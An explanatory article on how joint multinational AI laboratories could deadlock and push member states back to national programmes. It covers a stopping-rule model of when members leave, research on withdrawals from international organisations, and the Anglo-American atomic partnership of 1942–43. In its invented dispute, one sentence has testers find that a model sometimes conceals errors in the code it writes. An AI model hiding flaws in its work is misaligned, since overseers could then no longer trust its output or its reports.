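# Deadlock in a joint AI laboratory and the return to national programmes

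## What a joint AI laboratory is and when it is deadlocked

A joint AI laboratory is an organisation that several states own and govern together to develop AI models. The members contribute money, staff and computing power, and every member can use the models the laboratory trains with them. Researchers have published plans for such laboratories since 2023. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries announced a small one, the European Future AI Initiative, in the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

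One worry about these plans is that the owners could disagree and deadlock the laboratory. An owner that has waited long enough may then decide to build its own models. If a few owners do so, they will be racing each other.

No joint frontier AI laboratory has ever operated, so nobody can check this against experience with AI. The European one is due to start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The evidence comes from other things that states have tried to build together (atomic energy, rockets, fighter aircraft and a fusion reactor), and how far it applies to AI is debatable.

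### Models, weights and compute

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the program they define gives good answers. Anyone who copies these weights has a copy of the model.

Compute is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, with a data centre drawing five gigawatts and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

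A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a laboratory that trains one and then stops developing new models will soon no longer have a frontier model.

### Why states might want one

The most obvious reason for a joint laboratory is cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it (inference) to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain by sharing that cost, and each can then run the model as much as it needs. The essay puts the training cost of today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of several billion within a few years. By its figures, American firms had nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China 15% and Europe 5%. Brookings'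 *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own.

Proposals for a joint AI laboratory take several forms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics centre, whose members would share the cost of one large computing cluster. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would build frontier models to protect its members' sovereignty. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private frontier laboratory for countries outside the American and Chinese camps.

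The cost argument for a partnership is weaker if one company can come close to the leading models while spending less, because its country then has less need of partners. The OECD-site essay mentions two companies that did this, DeepSeek and Mistral, as a sign that a partnership would not have to match American budgets.

The main reason for other proposals is safety. Governments that race each other have an incentive to put less effort into keeping their systems under control, because caution takes time. A laboratory without serious rivals could slow down without being overtaken.

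- *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a paper from 2023, goes furthest: one exclusive facility for advanced AI and a moratorium on all such work elsewhere.
- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the United States lead a group of allies, with at least a short monopoly on AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.
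- Belfield's version is a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, which would bring frontier training runs together at heavily secured sites.
- Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look for operating rules in the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.
- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes, among other models, a "Safety Project" that would only do safety research, on models it gets from companies by agreement.

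A joint laboratory can also assure each member that it will not fall behind. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the clearest account of this. A model is code that can be copied for free, so a leading country could let another catch up at once by sharing its model, and would still have the use of it. But the other country might not trust the offer, because the leader could hand over a second-rate model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and making the result the best in the world. Each government would then know it was at the frontier, because it would have the same models as its rival and nobody would have better ones. They add that the two countries would have to split inference compute roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips to run it. They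 also acknowledge that the assurance lasts only while the joint laboratory keeps its lead.

A joint laboratory may well have members that joined for different reasons and will therefore judge the same event differently. If it does not train a new model for a year, a member that joined for safety may think the laboratory is doing its job, while one that joined so as not to fall behind will think it has failed.

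Some similar projects fall outside the definition. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that the European Commission picked a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a large open model in all 24 official EU languages. A quarrel among its participants would be a dispute between contractors, and no state would have to decide whether to return to a national programme.

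### Decisions that can block a laboratory

Six kinds of decision matter most. They differ in what stops while the members argue.

| Decision | What may divide the members | What happens in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a larger training run | The cost, and whether anyone understands the last model well enough to build a bigger one | The laboratory keeps its old model while others train new ones |
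| Releasing a model | Who may use it and for what; whether to publish the weights, which nobody can take back afterwards | A finished model lies unused |
| Responding to a safety finding | Whether to stop, retrain, restrict the model or carry on | Depends on the interim rule: the model keeps running, or it stays off |
| The site of the computers | Jobs, electricity, and which government could seize the machines | Construction waits |
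| The budget | The total, and who pays how much of it | Work continues until the money runs out |
| Admitting a member | The newcomer's money and chips against its access to the weights | Usually little, unless the next run depends on that money |

Forethought's draft treaty has a similar list of "major decisions" that would need more than a simple majority. The list includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to turn an applicant away. It also includes decisions that would come up only in some designs, such as which company gets the development contract.

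These decisions are linked. A larger run needs money and a site for the chips, so a member that dislikes the run can oppose it in the budget committee or insist on a site it knows the others will refuse. A dispute about the budget or the site may therefore really be about the run.

According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the European initiative's launch document does not settle how the states will divide the computing hours, which sites will supply them, or under what licences the laboratory will publish its models. These open questions are ordinary for a new organisation and no sign of trouble, since its members have not yet tried and failed to agree on them.

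### Deadlock, delay and agreed pause

A joint laboratory is deadlocked when its members cannot make a decision that the laboratory needs to continue, and no rule settles the matter.

Under this definition, a laboratory is not deadlocked if its members turn down a training run and its other work continues, because they have made a decision, even if some of them dislike it. Nor is it deadlocked by a bitter quarrel that the statutes settle. For example, if last year's budget carries over until there is a new one, the staff still get paid while the members argue. The same safety dispute can therefore block one laboratory and not another. A split vote leaves a model running if it stays in use until the members vote to withdraw it, but shuts it off if it needs fresh approval after every serious finding.

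Delay means that the work is late although nobody is blocking a necessary decision, for example because chips arrive late, a permit takes a year or partners lose interest. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, large data centres with partial public funding, are a recent case. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relies on another outlet's unnamed sources, building had not begun nearly two years after the announcement. Few companies wanted to rent the computing power, and only €1 billion of the promised €5 billion in EU money was available. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that the governments have yet to settle. The project is so far only delayed, but it would be deadlocked if the budget talks broke down and no fallback released the money.

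It can be hard to tell from outside whether a joint laboratory is deadlocked or only delayed, partly because a government that is blocking a decision has good reason to call the delay a technical review. In January 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that a European frontier AI initiative, backed by France, Germany and the Commission, would launch in late March. The seven-country initiative came in December. It seems likely that this is the same project under a slightly different name. If so, it was about eight months late, but the dates alone cannot show whether a government was holding it up.

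An agreed pause differs from a deadlock because the members have managed to make a decision. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a pause on a larger scale, in which the United States would stop frontier development for a month once AI passed certain capability thresholds and call other nations together to draft treaties. The computers are idle in both cases, but in an agreed pause like this one everyone knows why and when the stop ends. A pause without an end date is riskier because restarting takes a new decision, and the members may not be able to agree on it.

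The definition sets no minimum length for a deadlock. One that lasts a week probably harms nobody. The argument about national programmes concerns long deadlocks, and what counts as long depends on how fast AI is advancing outside the joint laboratory.

### Degrees of defection

A member defects when it shifts some or all of its money, staff or computing power from the joint laboratory to its own programme, whether or not it formally withdraws.

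The mildest step is to hold back the best people. A government sends competent engineers to the joint laboratory but keeps its best ones at home, or lets a secondment lapse and does not replace the person. The other partners will find this hard to prove because the headcount may not change. The next step is to pay slowly, by sending an instalment in the last permitted week or having the finance ministry ask for one more audit. Partners notice the delay, but the government can usually give an innocent explanation, which is sometimes true.

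Expanding a national programme is more serious and much easier to see, because parliaments vote on budgets and data centres are big. It is defection if the expansion uses people, chips or money that would otherwise have gone to the joint laboratory. A member does not defect by merely maintaining a hedging programme, meaning one it has kept from the start as insurance. Many states would already have one when they joined. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), for example, describes Japan's targeted domestic models and computing capacity as a "selective fallback". Under a plan like MAGIC, which includes a moratorium on outside work, even maintaining a hedging programme would break the agreement.

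The last degree is to leave, with formal notice and whatever the statutes say about debts and access to the models.

Forethought also uses "defection" for a case in which the United States, as host, seizes the joint data centres once they have produced AGI. The other kind of defection is withdrawal from the laboratory.

### An invented dispute

Five states own a laboratory, and its statutes require four votes out of five for any new training run. In January the director proposes a run ten times the size of the last. Two members object because testers have found that the current model sometimes conceals errors in the code it writes, and nobody can explain why. All five agree to wait until April while the testers investigate, but the testers' equipment arrives late and they report in June. The agreed wait until April is a pause, and the extra wait until June is a delay.

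The report is inconclusive. In July the large run gets three votes. A smaller run also gets three, because one member who opposed the large run supports it but one who supported the large run thinks the smaller one is a waste of money. A motion to spend the year on safety research instead gets two. The statutes have no provision for this, so the reserved chips stand idle and the laboratory is deadlocked.

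In September the member that pays the most lets the secondments of nine engineers expire and gives them posts at its national institute. It pays its autumn instalment late, in December. The following spring its parliament triples the institute's budget, partly with money set aside for the joint laboratory, and the institute begins a training run similar to the one the five members could not agree on. The member's minister still attends the laboratory's meetings. That October, the member gives notice that it will leave. Until then the laboratory has formally had five members, although the nine engineers left a year earlier.

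## Why a long deadlock could end in national programmes

In the invented dispute, the member that paid the most brought its engineers home in September, two months after the vote that split the laboratory. It could have left in July or stayed for another year of meetings. Each month a member stays in a deadlocked laboratory, it gives up something in return for a chance that the others will change their minds. If that chance shrinks and the sacrifice does not, the member will at some point do better alone.

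### The argument in steps

1. The deadlocked laboratory stops producing what its members joined for. They go on paying for staff, buildings and idle chips.
2. An outside competitor, meaning a company or state that the laboratory's decisions do not bind, keeps working. The laboratory has more ground to make up every month.
3. The members learn something from each month without a settlement. After one bad meeting they can reasonably think they are haggling. After twelve, some will suspect that there is no deal enough of them would vote for.
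4. At least one member could do something useful alone, because it has a national programme or can build one. It leaves, or starts moving people and money.
5. The laboratory is now smaller and poorer. The others have less reason to stay, and some follow.
6. The former members build separately, and each hurries because it does not know how far the others have got.

The last step does not follow from the rest. A state that leaves may buy access from a company, look for other partners or give up on building models. Two national programmes become a race only if each government speeds up because of the other. The fourth step limits the argument to some members, because a state with few engineers and no chips has a poor outside option (the best it can do if it leaves) however long the deadlock lasts.

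### When to stop waiting

A simple calculation makes the third and fourth steps more precise. Suppose a member reviews its position once a month and can put rough values on five things:

- J, what the laboratory is worth to it if the members settle and work resumes
- N, what its own national programme is worth
- K, the exit cost, such as lost contributions, lost access to models and damaged relations
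- c, what one more month of standing still costs, including ground lost to outside competitors
- p, the chance of a settlement in the coming month

If the member leaves now, it gets N − K. If it waits a month and then leaves unless there is a settlement, it pays c, gets J with probability p and gets N − K with probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worth

p × J + (1 − p) × (N − K) − c.

Subtracting N − K, the value of leaving now, gives p × (J − N + K) − c. The member should wait as long as this is not negative, that is, as long as

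p × (J − N + K) ≥ c.

J − N + K is how much the member would gain from a settlement, which would give it the better project and spare it the cost of leaving. The units do not matter, since multiplying every value by ten leaves the decision unchanged.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 80% of disputes like this one have a solution, and that in those disputes the members find it with a 20% chance each month. The other 20% never end. Nobody knows at the outset which kind of dispute this is, so the chance of a settlement in the first month is 80% of 20%, or 16%. Each month of failure makes the hopeless kind more likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance after n months that the dispute has a solution is

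0.8 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.2),

and p is a fifth of that. Let J − N be 40, K be 20 and c be 2. A settlement is then worth 60 more than leaving, and the member stays while p is at least 2/60, or 3.3%.

| Months without a settlement | Chance that a solution exists | p | Value of waiting one more month (p × 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 16.0% | 9.6 |
| 6 | 51% | 10.2% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 30% | 6.0% | 3.6 |
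| 13 | 18% | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| 14 | 15% | 3.0% | 1.8 |

At month 13, waiting another month is worth 2.2 to the member and costs 2, so it stays. At month 14, waiting is worth only 1.8, so it leaves. The cost of an idle month has not changed since the start, and a revived laboratory would still be worth 40 more to the member than its national programme, but the member now thinks a revival is too unlikely to justify waiting.

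In this example, the members settle 76% of disputes within fourteen months. Another 20% have no solution, so waiting longer would not settle them. In the remaining 3.5%, the member leaves even though the dispute would later have ended in agreement.

The rule covers only the next month. That is enough if p only falls, because if waiting another month is not worthwhile now, it will be even less worthwhile later. The rule fails when the members know that something is about to change. If an election in three months would bring a 30% chance of a settlement, the member in the example should wait for it even at month 14, because it would lose 6 by waiting but have a 30% chance of gaining 60.

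### Exit costs, competitors and hedges

Changing one or two of the values moves the date of departure, though not always by as much as one might expect.

| Situation | J − N | K | c | Member leaves at month | Disputes settled by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 40 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 76% |
| High exit cost | 40 | 60 | 2 | 17 | 78% |
| Strong outside competitor | 40 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 63% |
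| Hedge that makes idle months much cheaper | 30 | 10 | 1.2 | 14 | 76% |
| Hedge that makes idle months slightly cheaper | 30 | 10 | 1.8 | 12 | 75% |

Tripling the exit cost keeps the member in for three more months, but fewer than 2% of disputes are settled in that time. Nearly all the soluble disputes are over by month 14, so the member mostly spends the extra months in disputes that have no solution. If settlements came more slowly, with a monthly chance of 5% instead of 20% in a soluble dispute, the same increase would delay the departure from month 14 to month 35 and raise the share of disputes settled before the member leaves from 41% to 67%. High exit costs are therefore most useful where members are slow to agree but usually do.

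In the example, a strong competitor does more damage. When c is 6, the member leaves after seven months, and about 17 in 100 disputes end in a departure even though a solution existed.

The effect of a hedging programme is harder to predict. It makes leaving more attractive by lowering both K, because the member has a working team to return to, and J − N, because the national programme is already worth something. But it also lowers c, because the member keeps learning while the laboratory is idle and so loses less by waiting. In the fourth row of the table, these effects cancel out and the member leaves at month 14, as it would have done without a hedge. In the fifth row, the national programme makes up for less of what the member loses in an idle month, and the member leaves two months earlier.

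The calculation assumes that a member leaves all at once, but it can also withdraw gradually. A member that recalls nine engineers gives up much less than one that leaves, because it keeps its seat and will still share in the laboratory if it revives. Small defections are therefore likely well before month 14, and an observer who counted only formal departures would notice the trouble late.

### When one departure leads to another

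Suppose a second member has the same hopes as the first but an exit cost of 60, perhaps because its chips are in the joint data centre. If no other member left, it would stay until month 17. But the first member leaves at month 14, taking its money and engineers. A revived laboratory would now be weaker, so J − N falls from 40 to 25 for the second member. Its share of the bills also goes up, so c rises from 2 to 3. It now needs a p of at least 3/85, or 3.5%, to stay. Since p is 3.0%, it leaves at once. This is an exit cascade, because the second departure would have come later, or not at all, without the first.

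If the first member had left at month 8, the second would still have stayed until month 14, because p was about 8%, which easily justified the higher cost. One departure immediately triggers others only if the remaining members are already close to giving up.

The example also takes p as fixed, but a departure may well change it. If the member that leaves was blocking the decision, those who remain can agree. A rise in p from 3.0% to a little over 3.5% would be enough for the second member to wait another month. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) gives the whaling commission as an example. Japan had lobbied for years against the moratorium on commercial whaling, and when it announced its withdrawal, the smaller group that remained was more united against whaling. The paper also describes how a bad exit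 can deter others, as Britain's long departure from the European Union seems to have done. In the rule, this means the second member sees what happens to the first and revises its own K upwards. A rise from 60 to 76 would keep it in for one more month.

One state's withdrawal can also lead others to leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight states followed within five years: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), who describe this case in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, find that most withdrawals are isolated, but that others are more likely to follow when the state that leaves is economically or politically powerful.

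Members that leave at about the same time may also be responding to a common cause. Several states left the whaling commission close together because they disliked the same decision, and they might have left whatever the others did. Two members of a laboratory with identical values for J, N, K and c would both leave at month 14 without influencing each other. Calling such departures a cascade would require evidence that the first changed the second member's calculation, such as a budget paper that cites the higher contribution.

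### Threats, outside options and patience

In practice, the members help determine p by how they bargain, for example by threatening to leave. So far we have assumed that they only observe it.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. If exit is easy, the members who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. If exit is impossible, the others can ignore the complaints. A joint laboratory has the same problem with K. When K is very low, members leave over disputes they could have settled. When it is very high, a majority has little reason to listen to a member that cannot easily leave.

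States sometimes announce that they will leave an organisation to press it to change. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and withdrew the notice before it took effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas treat most withdrawals as a last attempt to change an organisation after voting, money and diplomacy have failed.

Under the outside option principle in bargaining theory, a national programme improves a member's deal with its partners only if the programme is worth more than the share the member would get without it. Suppose two equally patient states have to divide a benefit of 100 and would otherwise settle on 50 each. If one has a national programme worth 30 and the other has nothing, the first state's threat to leave is not believable, because it would be giving up 50 for 30. Its partner can ignore the threat, and the split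 stays at 50 each. A common shortcut instead gives the first state its 30 and splits the remaining 70, so that it ends up with 65. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against this shortcut in the laboratory, and the principle predicted the outcomes better.

A deadlock can make a threat to leave more believable. As p falls, so does the value of staying, and a national programme that was too weak to be a credible alternative in January may be a serious one a year later. A hedge can also affect the bargaining much earlier by lowering c, because a member that loses little from an idle month can hold out longer.

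Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that the ability to leave can hurt the bargainer who has it. In the model, a seller may break off talks and sell on the open market. Buyers who put a low value on the good would normally show this by replying slowly, but here they may lose the purchase if they wait. Because these buyers cannot signal as well by waiting, keen buyers no longer all accept at once, and the seller does worse. Something similar could happen in a laboratory whose largest member can leave at a day's notice, because the others would have little time to show, by holding out, that their objections were serious.

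In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) explains why states may take a long time to reach an agreement even when all of them would gain from it. In his account, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to make each other keep it. A long time horizon helps with enforcement, because a state that expects to deal with its partners for decades has more to lose by cheating. Earlier writers had concluded that long horizons make cooperation more likely, but Fearon showed that they can also prolong the bargaining.

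He models the bargaining as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and both would rather have either than none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. While they wait they go without the benefits of a deal, and there may be a growing risk that one of them breaks off and looks for other partners. The winner enjoys the better deal for as long as the agreement lasts. If the two deals differ in value by D a year and the states discount the future at a rate r, winning is worth D/r, which becomes enormous as r approaches zero. At the same time, a patient state loses little by giving in tomorrow instead of today. Both therefore hold out longer. Where the states hold out at all, the average delay in years is

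D / (r × (1 + s₁ + s₂ − D)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement, on a scale where the benefits of a deal add up to 1. In one of Fearon's examples D is 1, s₁ and s₂ are both 5, and r is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states agree within the first year 63% of the time. With r at 5% the average delay doubles to two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%.

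The same reasoning applies to how long a deal will last. States have more reason to fight over an arrangement that will last for decades than over one that will soon expire, so the members of a laboratory may hold out longer over where to put the data centre than over the licence for a single model.

The result is weaker if the states can divide the benefits in any proportion. In the standard models, states agree at once when many compromises are possible and each knows how much the other would lose by waiting. Delay can return if each state is unsure how much the other can bear, because holding out is then a way for a state to prove its endurance.

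Harder bargaining makes deadlocks last longer and end in a departure more often. In the stopping rule, it lowers the monthly chance of a settlement. If that chance is 10% in soluble disputes instead of 20%, the member in the starting example leaves at month 20, six months later, because each month without agreement is weaker evidence that the dispute is hopeless. Even with the extra time, the members settle only 70% of disputes by month 20, compared with 76% by month 14 in the original example.

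### How often states leave

Formal withdrawal from international organisations is rare. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and other records and counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. By some calculations, states carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. Many states that leave later return. The share is about half in the 2026 brief and 40% in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 article.

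In 2019, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined what makes states leave international organisations, using about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. They took each state's membership of each organisation, year by year, and estimated which conditions made a withdrawal more likely. They report that the main factors were a divergence between the state's preferences and those of the other members, and contagion from earlier exits. The level of democracy in the state and in the organisation also mattered, but nationalism did not. They add that a general belief among members that the organisation no longer fulfils its purpose is rarely the reason a state leaves.

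That last finding is awkward for the deadlock argument, in which members leave because the laboratory has stopped doing its job. The reason may be that many international organisations hold meetings, set standards and publish reports, and membership of an idle one costs little beyond the annual fee. When c is close to zero, members following the stopping rule stay for a very long time, which would explain why some organisations survive for years after they stop delivering much. A laboratory full of expensive chips should be different because staying in it costs more, but the withdrawal figures cover too few organisations that build anything to confirm this.

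They also leave out every defection short of an announced exit, such as the recall of the nine engineers in the invented dispute.

An organisation can survive a member's departure. The 2024 article follows 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and estimates how a withdrawal changes the risk of death in the following year. Withdrawals in general made no clear difference, even when several states left. But when a founding member withdrew, the estimated risk was roughly five times the usual level, with a margin of error from about 1.4 times to almost 20. This matters for a new laboratory because all or most of its members will be founders.

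The article also finds that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, and suggests that reform or greater unity among the remaining members may explain this. The estimate is so extreme that it probably means no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that losing the biggest contributor helps an organisation. A laboratory that depended on one member's chips would be in a worse position than most of the organisations in the sample.

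According to the 2026 brief, states that are losing power relative to others are more likely to leave because their bargaining position is about to get worse, while rising states have reason to wait. A member whose national AI programme is growing quickly might therefore stay and expect better terms next year. In the 2024 estimates, the risk of death for technical and scientific organisations was about half that for economic ones. The risk was higher for security organisations, though the evidence is weaker. A joint AI laboratory could resemble either a scientific or a security organisation, depending on why its members set it up.

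### Deadlock as a cover for leaving

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the decision to leave causes the deadlock, rather than the reverse. On this view, a government first decides to build its own models, perhaps after an election or a breakthrough at home. It does not want to be blamed for breaking up the laboratory, so it raises objections, rejects compromises and waits for the project to fail.

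The stopping rule can describe such a member. Suppose its national programme is now worth 30 more to it than the laboratory, so J − N is −30, and K is 20. Then J − N + K is −10, and the member would not wait for a settlement, however likely one was. It may still stay for a while to bring K down, because the others can hardly punish it for leaving a laboratory that no longer works.

Some of the theory supports the sceptic. In the study of international cooperation, "Deadlock" is a game in which the players have no common interest. Fearon quotes a warning from that literature that an observer who sees conflict should first consider whether there was any mutual interest. He also points out that states that do not expect to keep an agreement have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may talk for other political purposes. The withdrawal statistics also fit the sceptic's view. States that leave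 have often drifted away from the other members, and that drift could cause both the quarrel and the exit.

However, Fearon notes that in many case studies the lack of agreement left the states involved worse off, which suggests that they had something to gain from one. The many abandoned threats and frequent returns also suggest that many governments had not made up their minds. These patterns hold only on average, so explaining a particular departure requires looking at the order of events. If the member planned its national programme before the dispute began, or turned down terms it had itself proposed, the deadlock was probably a pretext for leaving. If it kept offering compromises and expanded its programme only after they failed, the deadlock is a better explanation.

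A rule that resolves disputes faster can persuade a member to stay if it is losing hope that the deadlock will end. The rule will not stop a member that has already decided to leave, although it would make leaving harder and remove the deadlock as an excuse.

### Deadlock as a brake

A member that joined for safety may welcome a stalled laboratory, although we have so far assumed that a stall is a loss to members. A member that welcomes the stall has a c of zero or less, so under the stopping rule it never leaves.

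For the others, the effect of a deadlock depends on what outsiders do. If companies and other states also slow down, every member loses less from an idle month. With c at 0.5 instead of 2, the member in the starting example stays until month 21. It still leaves eventually, because waiting for ever on a dispute with no solution is not worth even a small monthly loss. But by then the members have settled nearly every dispute that could end in agreement. If the outsiders carry on, however, they take the lead while the laboratory is stalled, and only the laboratory moves at the slower pace that the cautious member values.

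A deadlock is an unreliable way to slow AI development, because any member can start a national programme. A plan like MAGIC would prohibit this through its moratorium on outside work, but someone would have to inspect for violations and decide how to respond. If the same governments that cannot agree on a training run are responsible for this, the moratorium may fail along with the laboratory.

The cautious member can also bring about the outcome it fears. Because it loses nothing by waiting, it has little reason to accept a compromise, and its refusals lower p for everyone. A partner that is losing ground to an outside competitor will give up sooner and build its own models, outside any safety rules the cautious member helped to write.

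## Britain and the American atomic project, 1942 to 1958

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb, and their partnership stalled twice. In the winter of 1942–43 the Americans stopped sharing most of what they knew, and Britain waited until they agreed to resume. After the war the Americans stopped sharing again. This time Britain built its own bomb, and the two countries did not fully resume cooperation until 1958.

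The British had been ahead at first. In July 1941 a British scientific committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years. The government set up a programme under the deliberately misleading name Tube Alloys. That October, President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December. He said he was willing, but the programmes stayed separate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the work secret, and feared that the United States might withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

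Then the United States entered the war and began to spend far more than Britain could. After a visit in 1942 Michael Perrin, a senior Tube Alloys official, predicted that the Americans would "completely outstrip us" and then see no reason to include Britain, according to the Nuclear Museum. In July Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and urged a merger while Britain still had something to offer. But Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant had already decided they no longer needed British help. In October they persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should develop the bomb independently.

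### What the Americans withheld

A bomb needs either uranium enriched in its rare form, uranium-235, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. In December 1942 a committee under Bush considered how much to tell the British about each. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which the National Security Archive has published, compared three options: end the exchange, share everything, or share only what the other side could use during the war. The committee recommended the third, which meant the following:

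- **Gaseous diffusion**, a way of enriching uranium by forcing a gas through fine barriers: full exchange between the people designing the plants, because both countries were working on it.
- **Electromagnetic separation**, another way of enriching uranium: nothing, because Britain was not working on it.
- **Plutonium and heavy water**, a substance used in some reactors: scientific results but no plant designs.
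- **Bomb design**: nothing from the secret laboratory planned in New Mexico.

Bush and his colleagues reasoned that allies share military secrets only to help win the war they are fighting. Britain had told them that it would not build production plants during the war, so American plant designs would not help it fight. They also thought the work would be easier to keep secret within one country.

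The committee also assessed how a complete break would affect the United States. Losing British work on diffusion would "hinder somewhat but not seriously embarrass" the American effort. The project could also manage without the group in Canada that was being joined by the physicist Hans von Halban, who perhaps knew more than anyone else about heavy-water reactors. Canada might hold back heavy water from a plant at Trail that the Americans had paid for, but the plant would make only half a ton a month, and the committee expected American plants to make at least four times as much by January 1944. The committee was less certain about uranium ore, much of which came from Canada, although the United States had enough in hand or on the way for the wartime programme.

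American officials also suspected that some Tube Alloys managers, who came from the chemicals company ICI, wanted the information to build a profitable industry after the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought that a country doing ninety percent of the work should share no more than it had to. Roosevelt approved the restrictions before the end of December. Britain stopped sending scientists to America in retaliation, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

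To the British, this was a broken promise. Earlier in 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to share information without restriction, but they never put this in writing, so the Americans in charge could be unaware of it or pretend to be (International Churchill Society, 2013). In a telegram of 16 February 1943, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's special assistant, that the War Department wanted to hear about British experiments but refused to give any information about its own. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* lists further British requests on 27 February, 20 March and 14 April. In March Hopkins promised an answer soon, and in April he promised one by the following Monday.

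### The cost of a British bomb in wartime

In the meantime, the Tube Alloys directorate worked out what Britain would need to build a bomb alone.

| Item | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion plant making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium a day | Up to £3 million for research and up to £50 million to build |
| Reactor in Canada making 1 kg of plutonium a day | £5 million and up to five years |
| Heavy-water plants for the reactor | £5–10 million |
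| Uranium metal production | £1.5 million |

The work would also take 20,000 people, many of them highly skilled, as well as 500,000 tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity.

At the high end these sums total just under £70 million, or about $280 million at the wartime rate of roughly four dollars to the pound. Bush's committee estimated that the whole American programme would cost about $400 million. Both estimates were probably far too low, since the American project eventually cost about $2 billion.

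Time was an even bigger problem. According to *The British Mission*, a history of the British scientists who joined the American project, the planners concluded that an independent programme could not produce results soon enough to affect the war in Europe. The directorate unanimously advised trying again to win American cooperation before Britain started its own programme.

### The Quebec Agreement

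Churchill raised the matter with Roosevelt in Washington in May 1943. On 26 May he telegraphed Anderson that the president had agreed to resume the exchange, on the understanding that the weapon would be available for use in the war (catalogue summary, Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). The condition may have been a reply to the American argument that sharing with Britain would not help the war effort.

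Nothing changed for weeks because Roosevelt did not tell Bush. Churchill pressed again in July, and Hopkins reminded the president that he had made a firm commitment. On 20 July Roosevelt wrote to Bush, instructing him to resume a full exchange, but Bush was in London and did not see the letter for ten days. So on 22 July he and Stimson negotiated with Churchill over a question the president had already decided. Churchill told them he had no interest in commercial uses, and the British explained that they wanted nuclear weapons after the war.

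By then Bush and Conant also had their own reasons to settle. In March they had decided that the physicist James Chadwick and one or two other British scientists would be useful enough to justify telling them secrets about the bomb's design. The company building the American diffusion plant wanted British comments on its plans.

On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or share information about it with them only if both countries agreed. Britain let the American president decide its share of any commercial benefits after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about the agreement. British and American scientists working on the same subject would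 share all their information. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, and only as far as they helped to finish the bomb quickly.

This last provision was close to what Bush's committee had recommended in December. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used the vague wording to limit what each group could learn. Several British scientists arrived in North America on the day of the signing, found that nobody was allowed to talk to them, and went home. The detailed rules for the exchange took effect on 14 December, a year after Bush's report.

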